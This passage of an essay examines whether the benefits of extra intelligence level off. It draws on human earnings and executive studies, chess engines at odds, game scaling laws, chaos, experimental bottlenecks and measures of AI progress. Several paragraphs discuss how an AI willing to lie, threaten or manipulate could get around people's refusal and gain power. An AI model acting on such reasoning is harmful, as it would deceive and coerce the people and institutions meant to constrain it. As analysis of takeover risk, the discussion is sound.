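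Nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the countries. Persistent Ruminator suggests age, because the Swedish plateau looks weaker among men 20 years into their careers, but both main results use earnings from about age 35 to 45. Terviö considers whether future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, making their scores less accurate. He also considers whether the Swedish figures leave out income that business owners take as dividends or capital gains instead of wages. In Finland, excluding income from people's own businesses barely changed the result.

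Studies of wages alone miss capital income, which rises more steeply with cognitive ability than labour earnings do. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) compared the test scores of more than a million men in Sweden with their incomes between 2005 and 2007. One standard deviation of ability was associated with about 20 percent more labour earnings and about 60 percent more capital income. Men with higher scores also earned higher returns on the shares they owned.

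Family background explains only part of the relationship between ability and capital income. When Bastani and his co-authors compared brothers, the relationship weakened by about two-fifths but was still more than twice as strong as the one between ability and labour earnings. Allowing for whether a man had received an inheritance made little difference.

### Chief executives and selection on several traits

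The Swedish army also had psychologists interview each conscript and rate his persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, combined these ratings with test scores and height for 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. They defined a large company as one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

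The median chief executive of a large company ranked above 83 percent of men in cognitive ability, 92 percent in the psychologists' rating and 74 percent in height. Adams and her colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The psychologists' rating received 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. The median executive ranked above 95 percent of men on this combined measure and above 99.9 percent in pay.

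The table uses the shares that Adams and her co-authors report to calculate how over-represented each cognitive score is among the heads of large companies. These executives' average rank, the 83rd percentile, can suggest that ability stops helping beyond that point, but it doesn't show how the chance of leading a large company changes with score.

| Cognitive score (1 to 9) | Share of all men | Share of large-company chief executives | Ratio |
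|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 |

A man with the top score was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man with a score of 6 or below. There were only about 145 such executives, so the last row is based on roughly 25 men, and the jump from 2.6 to 4.3 may be partly luck. Still, there is no sign here that the advantage stops growing.

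Most of these executives nevertheless scored below 9, partly because few men score 9 and partly because the job also requires other things. If a career depended equally on ten unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, someone at the 99.9th percentile of the total would be 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If that advantage were spread evenly across the traits, he would be 3.09/√10 = 0.98 standard deviations above the mean in each one. This puts him at the 84th percentile, almost exactly where the median large-company executive is in cognitive ability.

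Every trait in this example adds to the total at a constant rate, without limit. One more standard deviation of cognitive ability would move the same man from 1 in 1,000 on the total to about 1 in 3,000. His average on each trait is modest because people who are good at most of ten things are much more common than people who are extraordinary at one and no worse than good at the rest. When an employer selects on more traits, the people chosen will be less exceptional in any one of them.

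Among the chief executives, pay rose with ability in nearly a straight line. Adams and her co-authors split the highest cognitive score into four groups, each containing about 1 percent of men, and the line still fitted well after they allowed for company size. If very high intelligence handicapped executives, the effect should have appeared in these four groups, but it did not.

But the three traits together accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in executives' pay. The link is weak partly because these men had already passed a demanding selection, which narrowed the differences between them. Large-company executives earned about 12 times as much as ordinary workers, and 9.7 times as much after the researchers allowed for the three traits. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company executive. About 18,000 of them worked in management,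 and 3,610 ran smaller companies. Adams and her co-authors suggest that experience, connections and luck separated the few who reached the top from the rest.

Michael Böhm and colleagues, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found that wages in Swedish finance surged although the industry's workers became no more talented, either on average or at the top. They think the workers were capturing a growing share of the industry's excess profits. Pay of this kind is weak evidence of what ability can do, because it depends on where a person works.

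### Where extra ability may stop helping

Two other studies are harder to explain away because they examine how outcomes vary with ability. In *General Mental Ability and pay*, Ganzach, Gotlibobski and colleagues (2013) studied 4,591 Americans who worked full time in 1993, when they were around 30. They related the logarithm of hourly pay to ability, job complexity, the squares of both, and their interaction. The coefficient was 0.146 on ability and −0.031 on its square, so each additional step in ability added less to log pay than the one before.

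These coefficients imply that in a job of average complexity, a rise in IQ from 100 to 115 goes with about 12 percent more pay, and a rise from 115 to 130 with about 5 percent more. In a job one standard deviation more complex than average, the same two steps go with 18 and 11 percent more.

These figures compare people in equally complex jobs, so they leave out the benefit abler people tend to get from moving into more complex jobs, where ability is worth more. When Ganzach and his co-authors left out the interaction between ability and job complexity, the coefficient on squared ability shrank to −0.010 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Returns to ability can therefore diminish within a job but stay roughly steady over a career.

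The study also provides little evidence about the extremes, because the researchers excluded anyone more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean on any measure. They interpret the curve as showing a cutoff above which ability adds nothing to performance. Their equation cannot establish that, because its squared term forces the fitted curve to bend smoothly and eventually turn downward, whether or not real pay does.

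*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) goes further and argues that a leader can be too intelligent. It tests a theory that Simonton published in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader's reasoning only if they are no more than about one standard deviation less intelligent than the leader, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The best level of intelligence for a leader is then the one that maximises the share of the group who can follow minus the share who can criticise.

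When a leader is 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average intelligence, 30.6 percent of the group are less able but close enough to follow, and 11.5 percent are more able, a difference of 19.1 points. At two standard deviations, the shares are 13.6 and 2.3 percent, a difference of 11.3 points. At three, only about 2 percent of the group can follow. The optimum is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average, and it rises with that average.

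To test this, Antonakis and his co-authors recruited 379 middle managers working in 30 countries and collected ratings of their leadership from 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses. They had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers, whose average IQ was about 111. They expected ratings to peak at an IQ of about 124, assuming subordinates averaged 106. On eight of ten measures of good leadership, ratings rose with intelligence and then fell, peaking on average near 120. By 128, higher intelligence clearly went with lower ratings. Very bright managers were not rated worse on harmful styles such as neglecting their staff, so the British Psychological Society concluded that they were struggling to use good approaches rather than adopting bad ones.

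The decline rests on very few people, since only about ten of the 171 managers scored above 128 if their scores followed a bell curve. The researchers also used a squared term, so steep gains among less intelligent managers could have helped produce the apparent fall among the brightest. And in Simonton's theory, leaders never simplify a message, because doing so would seem condescending or unsophisticated, but good teachers simplify all the time.

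The Swedish executives fit the theory poorly. Men with the top cognitive score, which begins at an IQ of about 126, were the most over-represented among the heads of large companies. But executives deal mostly with other able managers, so the gap in ability between these men and the people they led may have been smaller than their scores suggest.

The managers' ratings measured how other people saw them, not whether their decisions were right. Antonakis and his co-authors describe a similar pattern among American presidents, the brightest of whom performed better in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". According to the University of Lausanne, Antonakis expects a very high IQ to cause fewer problems in strategic roles, where people judge a leader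 by whether targets were met and do not have to follow the leader's reasoning.

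## Tasks that limit what extra ability can buy

Anyone who spends an afternoon playing noughts and crosses can learn to force a draw. Neither a genius nor a computer can do better against a careful opponent. A task ceiling is the best result that any person or machine could achieve on a task, and extra ability doesn't help a player who has already reached it. The same ability might help a great deal at chess. The returns to ability therefore depend on the task as well as the mind.

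A ceiling can also be low because the task is too hard for anyone. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) points out that even a superintelligence would have little room to outperform people at such a task. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of pinball. After a few bounces nobody can predict where the ball will go, so nobody can plan the next shot. Chess lies between these extremes. People play it far from perfectly, and better players keep winning more, so it is a good place to measure superhuman ability.

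### Chess with a piece missing

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, while the best chess engines are rated above 3600, according to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Under the Elo formula, a gap of about 720 points would give Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1.6 percent, or roughly three draws and no wins in a hundred games. This figure is approximate because engines earn their ratings against one another. Another way to measure the gap is to remove some of the engine's pieces, known as giving odds, until the contest is even.

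Several people outside the main project have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that in 2024 one of these versions started without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15 to 3, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. Until then, the best engine result against grandmasters at that handicap and speed was three wins, eight draws and ten losses. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players of fast chess, later lost to Leela 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds.

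The most recent contest was even harder for the engine, which gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games of blitz, in which each player has a few minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international masters (the next title down) tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost more games than he won on his first day but eventually won 20 to 14.

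People do much better against a handicapped chess engine when they have more time. In November 2025, players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against an engine that was missing a rook and playing at blitz speed. The engine won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that the engine performed like a player rated 2321. With the same handicap, it had performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The humans' extra thinking time therefore lowered the engine's performance by about 600 points.

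Kaufman estimates that at these slower speeds a person rated about 2600 would break even against an engine playing without a knight, and a person rated about 2400 against one playing without a rook. If the engine's full strength is about 3600, these estimates make the knight worth about 1000 rating points and the rook about 1200.

| Engine starts | Human rating needed to break even | Cost to the engine | Expected score for a player rated 2882 |
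|---|---|---|---|
| With all its pieces | 3600 | none | 2% |
| Without a knight | 2600 | 1,000 points | 84% |
| Without a rook | 2400 | 1,200 points | 94% |

Starting without a piece would be a smaller handicap in blitz, where a rook is worth only about 700 rating points, judging by the engine's results against the top grandmasters.

Superhuman ability brings enormous returns in chess, but a modest head start can cancel them. The best human would rarely even draw against a top engine from an equal start, but would usually win if the engine started without a knight. The outcome also depends on the opponent's mistakes. An engine that started without a rook would lose to a perfect player, however able the engine was. In Jerusalem, the engine won by keeping positions complicated until people made mistakes. Nobody beat it there with an accuracy below 97 percent, as scored by another engine.

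### How draws hide differences

When both players are close to perfect, most of their games are drawn and ratings are a poor guide to who is better. Twice in the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest between engines, the two finalists drew 81 of their 100 games. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists two finals that Stockfish won by 59 points to 41, one in early 2018 and one in 2026. The Elo formula gives Stockfish the same lead both times, about 63 points, even though it won 20 games and lost 2 in 2018, and won 41 and lost 23 in 2026.

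Draws account for the difference, falling from 78 in the 2018 final to 36 in the 2026 final. The organisers choose the opening moves, and over the years they have chosen more lopsided ones. Each engine plays an opening from both sides, so it often wins when it starts with the advantage and loses when the sides are swapped. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on which openings the organisers choose.

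Two chess engines that never lost from the normal starting position would draw every game against each other and have equal ratings. One of them might still be much better at beating people when starting without a rook. A tie on one task is poor evidence that two minds are equally able, because both may have reached the best result the task allows.

### What more computation buys

Hex is a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and it cannot end in a draw. The board can be any size, so researchers can make the game harder without changing the rules. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned entirely by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero method. An older program played perfectly on these boards, so Jones could compare the networks with perfect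 play.

On every board, the best networks played no better than chance until Jones used a certain minimum of computation to train them. Above that minimum, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, until they reached perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size raised the minimum fourfold and the computation needed for perfect play sevenfold. It also added 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play. The same tenfold increase in computation could therefore add 500 points on a large board but nothing on a small one where play was already perfect.

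At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, a network with twice its opponent's computation wins about 70 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may give a network a pool of strategies in proportion to its computation, and that the player with the better strategy wins. The match is not exact, since drawing ten times as many numbers would give odds of 10 to 1, while 500 Elo points correspond to about 18 to 1.

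Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Each time computation was multiplied by a given factor, Elo rose by the same amount. Each further 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last but multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so here too whether returns diminish depends on the choice of units.

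Jones's results also show how a task can have a perfect solution that would take too long to compute. Learning perfect play on a 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the time kept increasing sevenfold with each step in board size, an 11×11 board would take about six days and a 19×19 board nearly 100,000 years. Using a thousand cards would make up for only three or four of those steps.

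A more able mind might avoid this work by finding a shortcut. In Hex, a short proof by John Nash shows that the first player can always force a win on a board of any size, though it doesn't give the winning moves. For many hard problems, nobody knows whether a full shortcut exists. A player can still beat people without one, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent, not playing perfectly.

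### Forecasts and chaos

Chance limits how accurate predictions can be. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. Once a person has noticed the bias, greater ability can't improve their predictions.

Chaotic systems follow definite laws and would be predictable if measured perfectly, but small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless after five days. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about ten days. A second thousandfold improvement would add only about ten more. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns to reducing the initial uncertainty.

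AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a bumper after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, someone who can locate the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Measuring ten million times more precisely would add only ten more bounces, and no measurement could extend the prediction beyond that.

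Weather forecasts may not have reached their limit yet. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, while *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to this kind of argument, puts the limit at two weeks. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports that the fast growth of tiny disturbances is not what currently limits weather forecasts. It also describes Selz and Craig's finding that these disturbances grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere. Better models could therefore still improve forecasts, but a model that fails to reproduce this growth could make its forecasts look more reliable than they are.

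Chaos limits detailed predictions more than it limits useful knowledge. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a given day next year, but anyone can predict that January will be colder than July. A superintelligence might be much better at finding such regularities. It might also intervene so that it had less to predict. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which can swing chaotically. Rapid vibration forces it to stand upright, which makes its position easy to predict. In a comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reader argued more generally that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Skilled pinball players, for example, score mostly from the parts of the table where the ball behaves predictably.

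But control has its own difficulties. The pendulum stays upright only while somebody keeps shaking it. AI Impacts notes that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their efforts every day as new uncertainty grew. Cloud seeding can influence rainfall, but nobody has the equipment to steer a hurricane. In a market or a war, other people would also be trying to control the outcome. The argument for control therefore works best for an agent that already has considerable power over its surroundings.

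### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for the results of experiments. Researchers who thought a hundred times faster would finish in just over six years. If they thought a million times faster, they would save only another two weeks.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a general way to analyse such cases. It uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and Amodei argues that greater intelligence likewise helps less when something else is in short supply. For example, cells grow at their own speed, and physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from particle accelerators to choose among them. The other limits Amodei lists are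 chaos, the laws of physics, and constraints from other people, including legal rules and habits.

Amodei nevertheless expects these limits to loosen over time, as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around many of them. A cleverer biologist might replace an animal experiment with a faster one in a dish, or design a better instrument for collecting the missing data. In the drug example, halving the necessary experiments would save three years, far more than any further increase in the speed of thought could. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up many others, as CRISPR gene editing did, and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

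One of Amodei's reasons for his tenfold estimate is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Both observations have other explanations. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts money and students, which make a second more likely. And the missed opportunities are obvious only in hindsight, when people have forgotten the equally promising ideas that would have failed. The estimate is a plausible guess by someone who has worked in the field, but he has no direct measurement to support it.

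Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In an online discussion of his essay, one asked how anybody could be confident that most of the bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided, given more intellectual labour than civilisation had ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people do. Robots would help where the delay comes from a shortage of workers, but a drug trial that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years unless regulators agreed to accept some earlier sign that the drug works.

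### Other people's consent

Regulators, voters, customers and employees can refuse to cooperate with a plan, however good the reasons for it. How much this limits an agent depends on what the agent is willing to do. Amodei points out that an AI system with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way. A system willing to lie or threaten would be less constrained, so people's ability to refuse protects them less against dangerous systems than against well-intentioned ones.

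Persuasion might offer another way around refusal. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that superhuman intelligence would help much with it. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy or a dog out of a bone has seen how little an advantage in intelligence can achieve. AI Impacts adds that some brain activity appears to be chaotic, typically on a timescale of less than a second. If so, a machine could not test its arguments on an exact simulation of the listener, because the simulation and the person would soon diverge. AI Impacts admits that it has not made the obvious check of studying how well the most effective human brainwashing works.

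Swindlers and demagogues succeed by using general knowledge of what people want and fear, without simulating anyone's brain. They can also choose their audience. A fraudster who can fool only one person in a thousand will find ten victims among ten thousand. The chaos argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a manipulator could precisely control a particular person, but it offers little reassurance about a large population in which the manipulator needs only a few helpers.

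### Long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman expect AI to become far better than people at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Their main argument concerns strategies that take years and whose value becomes clear only after someone has carried them out. They expect superhuman ability to help much less with these, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule over a short horizon, but everybody's errors grow as the horizon lengthens, until the forecaster does no better than the rule.

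Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both have excellent software and excellent forecasts for the next few months. The second company can benefit from its superhuman chief executive only if there are long-range strategies that people could not devise with the same tools, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence of any. Such a strategy might also have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by working through thousands of possible replies. The board would then have to follow it blindly for years.

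Barak and Edelman also note that Swedish executives and politicians have lower average test scores than doctors, but these averages do not show whether greater ability would make someone better at those jobs. AI Impacts thinks that unpredictability makes a superintelligent strategist's advantage smaller than one might expect, but sees no reason in Barak and Edelman's argument to think the advantage is close to zero.

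A more serious difficulty is that a long-range advantage can come from many short-range ones. Suppose neither company can predict events more than a month ahead, but the AI-run company makes slightly better decisions and grows one percentage point faster each month. If its rival doesn't grow at all, the AI-run company will be 3.3 times its original size after ten years. Money, knowledge and equipment accumulate, whereas a good weather forecast for Monday does not improve the weather a month later. Similarly, in Leela's odds games, the engine usually makes up for its missing rook by gaining a little at a time as its opponents make errors.

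Barak and Edelman could answer that the human-run company has the same short-range tools, so its decisions should be just as good. This depends on whether a human chief executive can direct those tools without slowing them down, and whether the tools are trustworthy. Chess is a discouraging precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything.

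Companies might keep human leaders for longer than chess teams did, because boards would be slow to trust a machine's strategy. People can test a chess engine over thousands of games in a day, but a ten-year strategy produces only one result, which may be due to luck. A board could judge an AI system on its monthly decisions and gradually give it longer-term ones. The board would then be relying on the system's record in tasks it could check to trust it with tasks it could not.

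A very able agent also has some choice about where to compete. If forecasting elections offers little reward for extra ability, the agent can design software instead, or work on mathematics, where AI systems have recently made rapid gains and progress doesn't depend on slow biological experiments. It could spend the money it earns on a larger laboratory or a more precise instrument, which would relax the limits on its other work. An agent with a fixed goal has less choice. For example, a company that wants approval for a particular drug must still run the trial its regulator requires.

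## What better AI models have gained so far

Studies of gifted people only cover ability up to that of the most capable humans. AI developers, however, release a more capable model every few months, and in several fields the latest models perform at or above the level of human experts. If extra ability stopped mattering near that level, the newest models would be able to do little that slightly older ones could not.

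Some figures about AI progress have little bearing on what better models have gained. A test score can stop rising because the test has no harder questions, and a company's revenue can grow because more people have signed up, without any change in what its models can do.

### Predicting the next token

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model's loss on it is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average over text that the developers kept out of training, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale:

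perplexity = e^loss, and loss = ln(perplexity)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average loss is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39 = 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from this one process, so loss is the key to tracking progress. He published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, the 2022 model behind the first ChatGPT, as part of a proposal that developers use loss to set common limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured these losses on its internal code. The table converts Pachocki's figures, as reported in overfeed.news'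 *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), assuming natural logarithms. The last column is the geometric average of the probabilities each model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity (loss) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

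By this measure progress looks slight, because ten percentage points separate a model that could write a passable school essay from one that found solutions to problems professional mathematicians had not solved.

Equal reductions in loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in ability, because loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a difficult argument. If the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, its loss falls by only 0.0045. If the probability it assigns to half of all tokens rises from 90 to 91 percent, perhaps because it has become better at predicting indentation, its loss falls slightly more, by 0.0055.

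Small gains also compound over a long task. If a proof has 100 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets 95 percent of steps right will succeed 0.6 percent of the time. At 97 percent it succeeds 5 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time.

Loss also has a floor, since no predictor could guess every variable name a programmer will choose. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.6, the avoidable part of the loss would have fallen by more than half between the first and last rows of the table, from 0.39 to 0.16.

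Even someone who knew the losses in advance could not have predicted which abilities to expect. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an older forum discussion, contains the same complaint about a related measure. No one could tell from the scores alone why a model at 0.80 is useful when one at 0.90 is nearly useless. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but what they would be cannot be predicted from the number alone.

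### Doubts about the curve

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five to six months. Raschka (2026) takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining is still not plateauing, as he claims in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

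Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports this concern on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He doubts that Ord is right, but grants that it is possible because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text.

The blog also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not be adjusted for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that needed 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code would show an 11 percent higher loss per token without being any worse. This could have hidden some of the progress before 2026, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards unless the tokens changed again.

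A further criticism, posted on Ord's account, is that developers now train their models more heavily on code. Loss on code would then fall faster than the models improved at anything else. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the perplexity of models whose parameters anyone can download on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three measures correlated strongly, and it made little difference which one he used to predict the models' ability. None of these models was used to produce OpenAI's curve, so his results make Ord's criticism less likely to matter but don't rule it out.

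### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct solution or a working program. They also train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki says this training does not improve perplexity. Judging the finished model requires a measure of general ability.

A single benchmark can track improvement in AI models for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model could not legitimately score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4's score and that ceiling, so the small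 last gain need not mean that ability is leveling off.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the problem by pooling many benchmarks of different difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how its index places models and benchmarks on one scale. The method is rather like an Elo rating, except that models are matched against benchmarks instead of one another, and researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Anthropic has its own version, built mostly on internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI* warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

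In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used this internal index to show how much a model's loss does not measure. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report by oaoage, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
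| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because it is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Pretraining also helps, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and neither is a reasoning model. Kaplan found a similar spread among three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. The Rupture Brief notes that these losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code.

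Ivanov estimated how much of the recent improvement came from sources other than pretraining. He used perplexity and release date to predict the public index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (between 35 and 75 percent) did not depend on lower perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' models.

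At OpenAI the share was probably higher for a time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the progress came from later training. Measuring ability by loss would have shown a long plateau while the models were getting much better.

Loss and ability are now improving together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's figures, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors. The model also scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in the report that people tend to overestimate how much computation the company's models take to train. If he is right, better methods probably account for a good part of the gains.

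### Problems nobody had solved

An index score shows that one model is more capable than another, but not what the extra capability is useful for. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that no one has solved. A model that solved one would have done something people had not managed, and many hard ones remain.

OpenAI carried out such a test on a large scale in October 2026, when it released hundreds of mathematical papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. The model made progress on 372, solving 63 percent of those completely and special cases of another 27 percent. Ninety of the 372 are on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At least three of the results are of the calibre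 that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

Details of the release suggest that the results came from ability rather than an enormous number of attempts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from one AI agent working from one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. They also count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, but a general proof usually needs an argument.

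The model completely solved only about 6 percent of the problems it attempted, but no human had solved any of them. Measuring the returns to ability properly would require older models' results on the same 4,000 problems. Pachocki's figures are a rough substitute. In them, major mathematical results begin at a loss of about 0.76, well below the losses of GPT-4 and o3.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used another unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Many of the best mathematicians had worked on it, so it is hard to defend the view that returns to cognitive ability plateau at the level of the best human minds, at least in mathematics.

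The gains have been more modest in the search for unusual elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3 and y = 5. They can combine known solutions to produce new ones, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the rest. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, 2026).

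Those searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks can grow without limit. The record may be approaching a task ceiling if there is a highest possible rank. Otherwise, further progress may depend on a better idea than Elkies's, and the models have not yet produced one.

### Faster research at Anthropic

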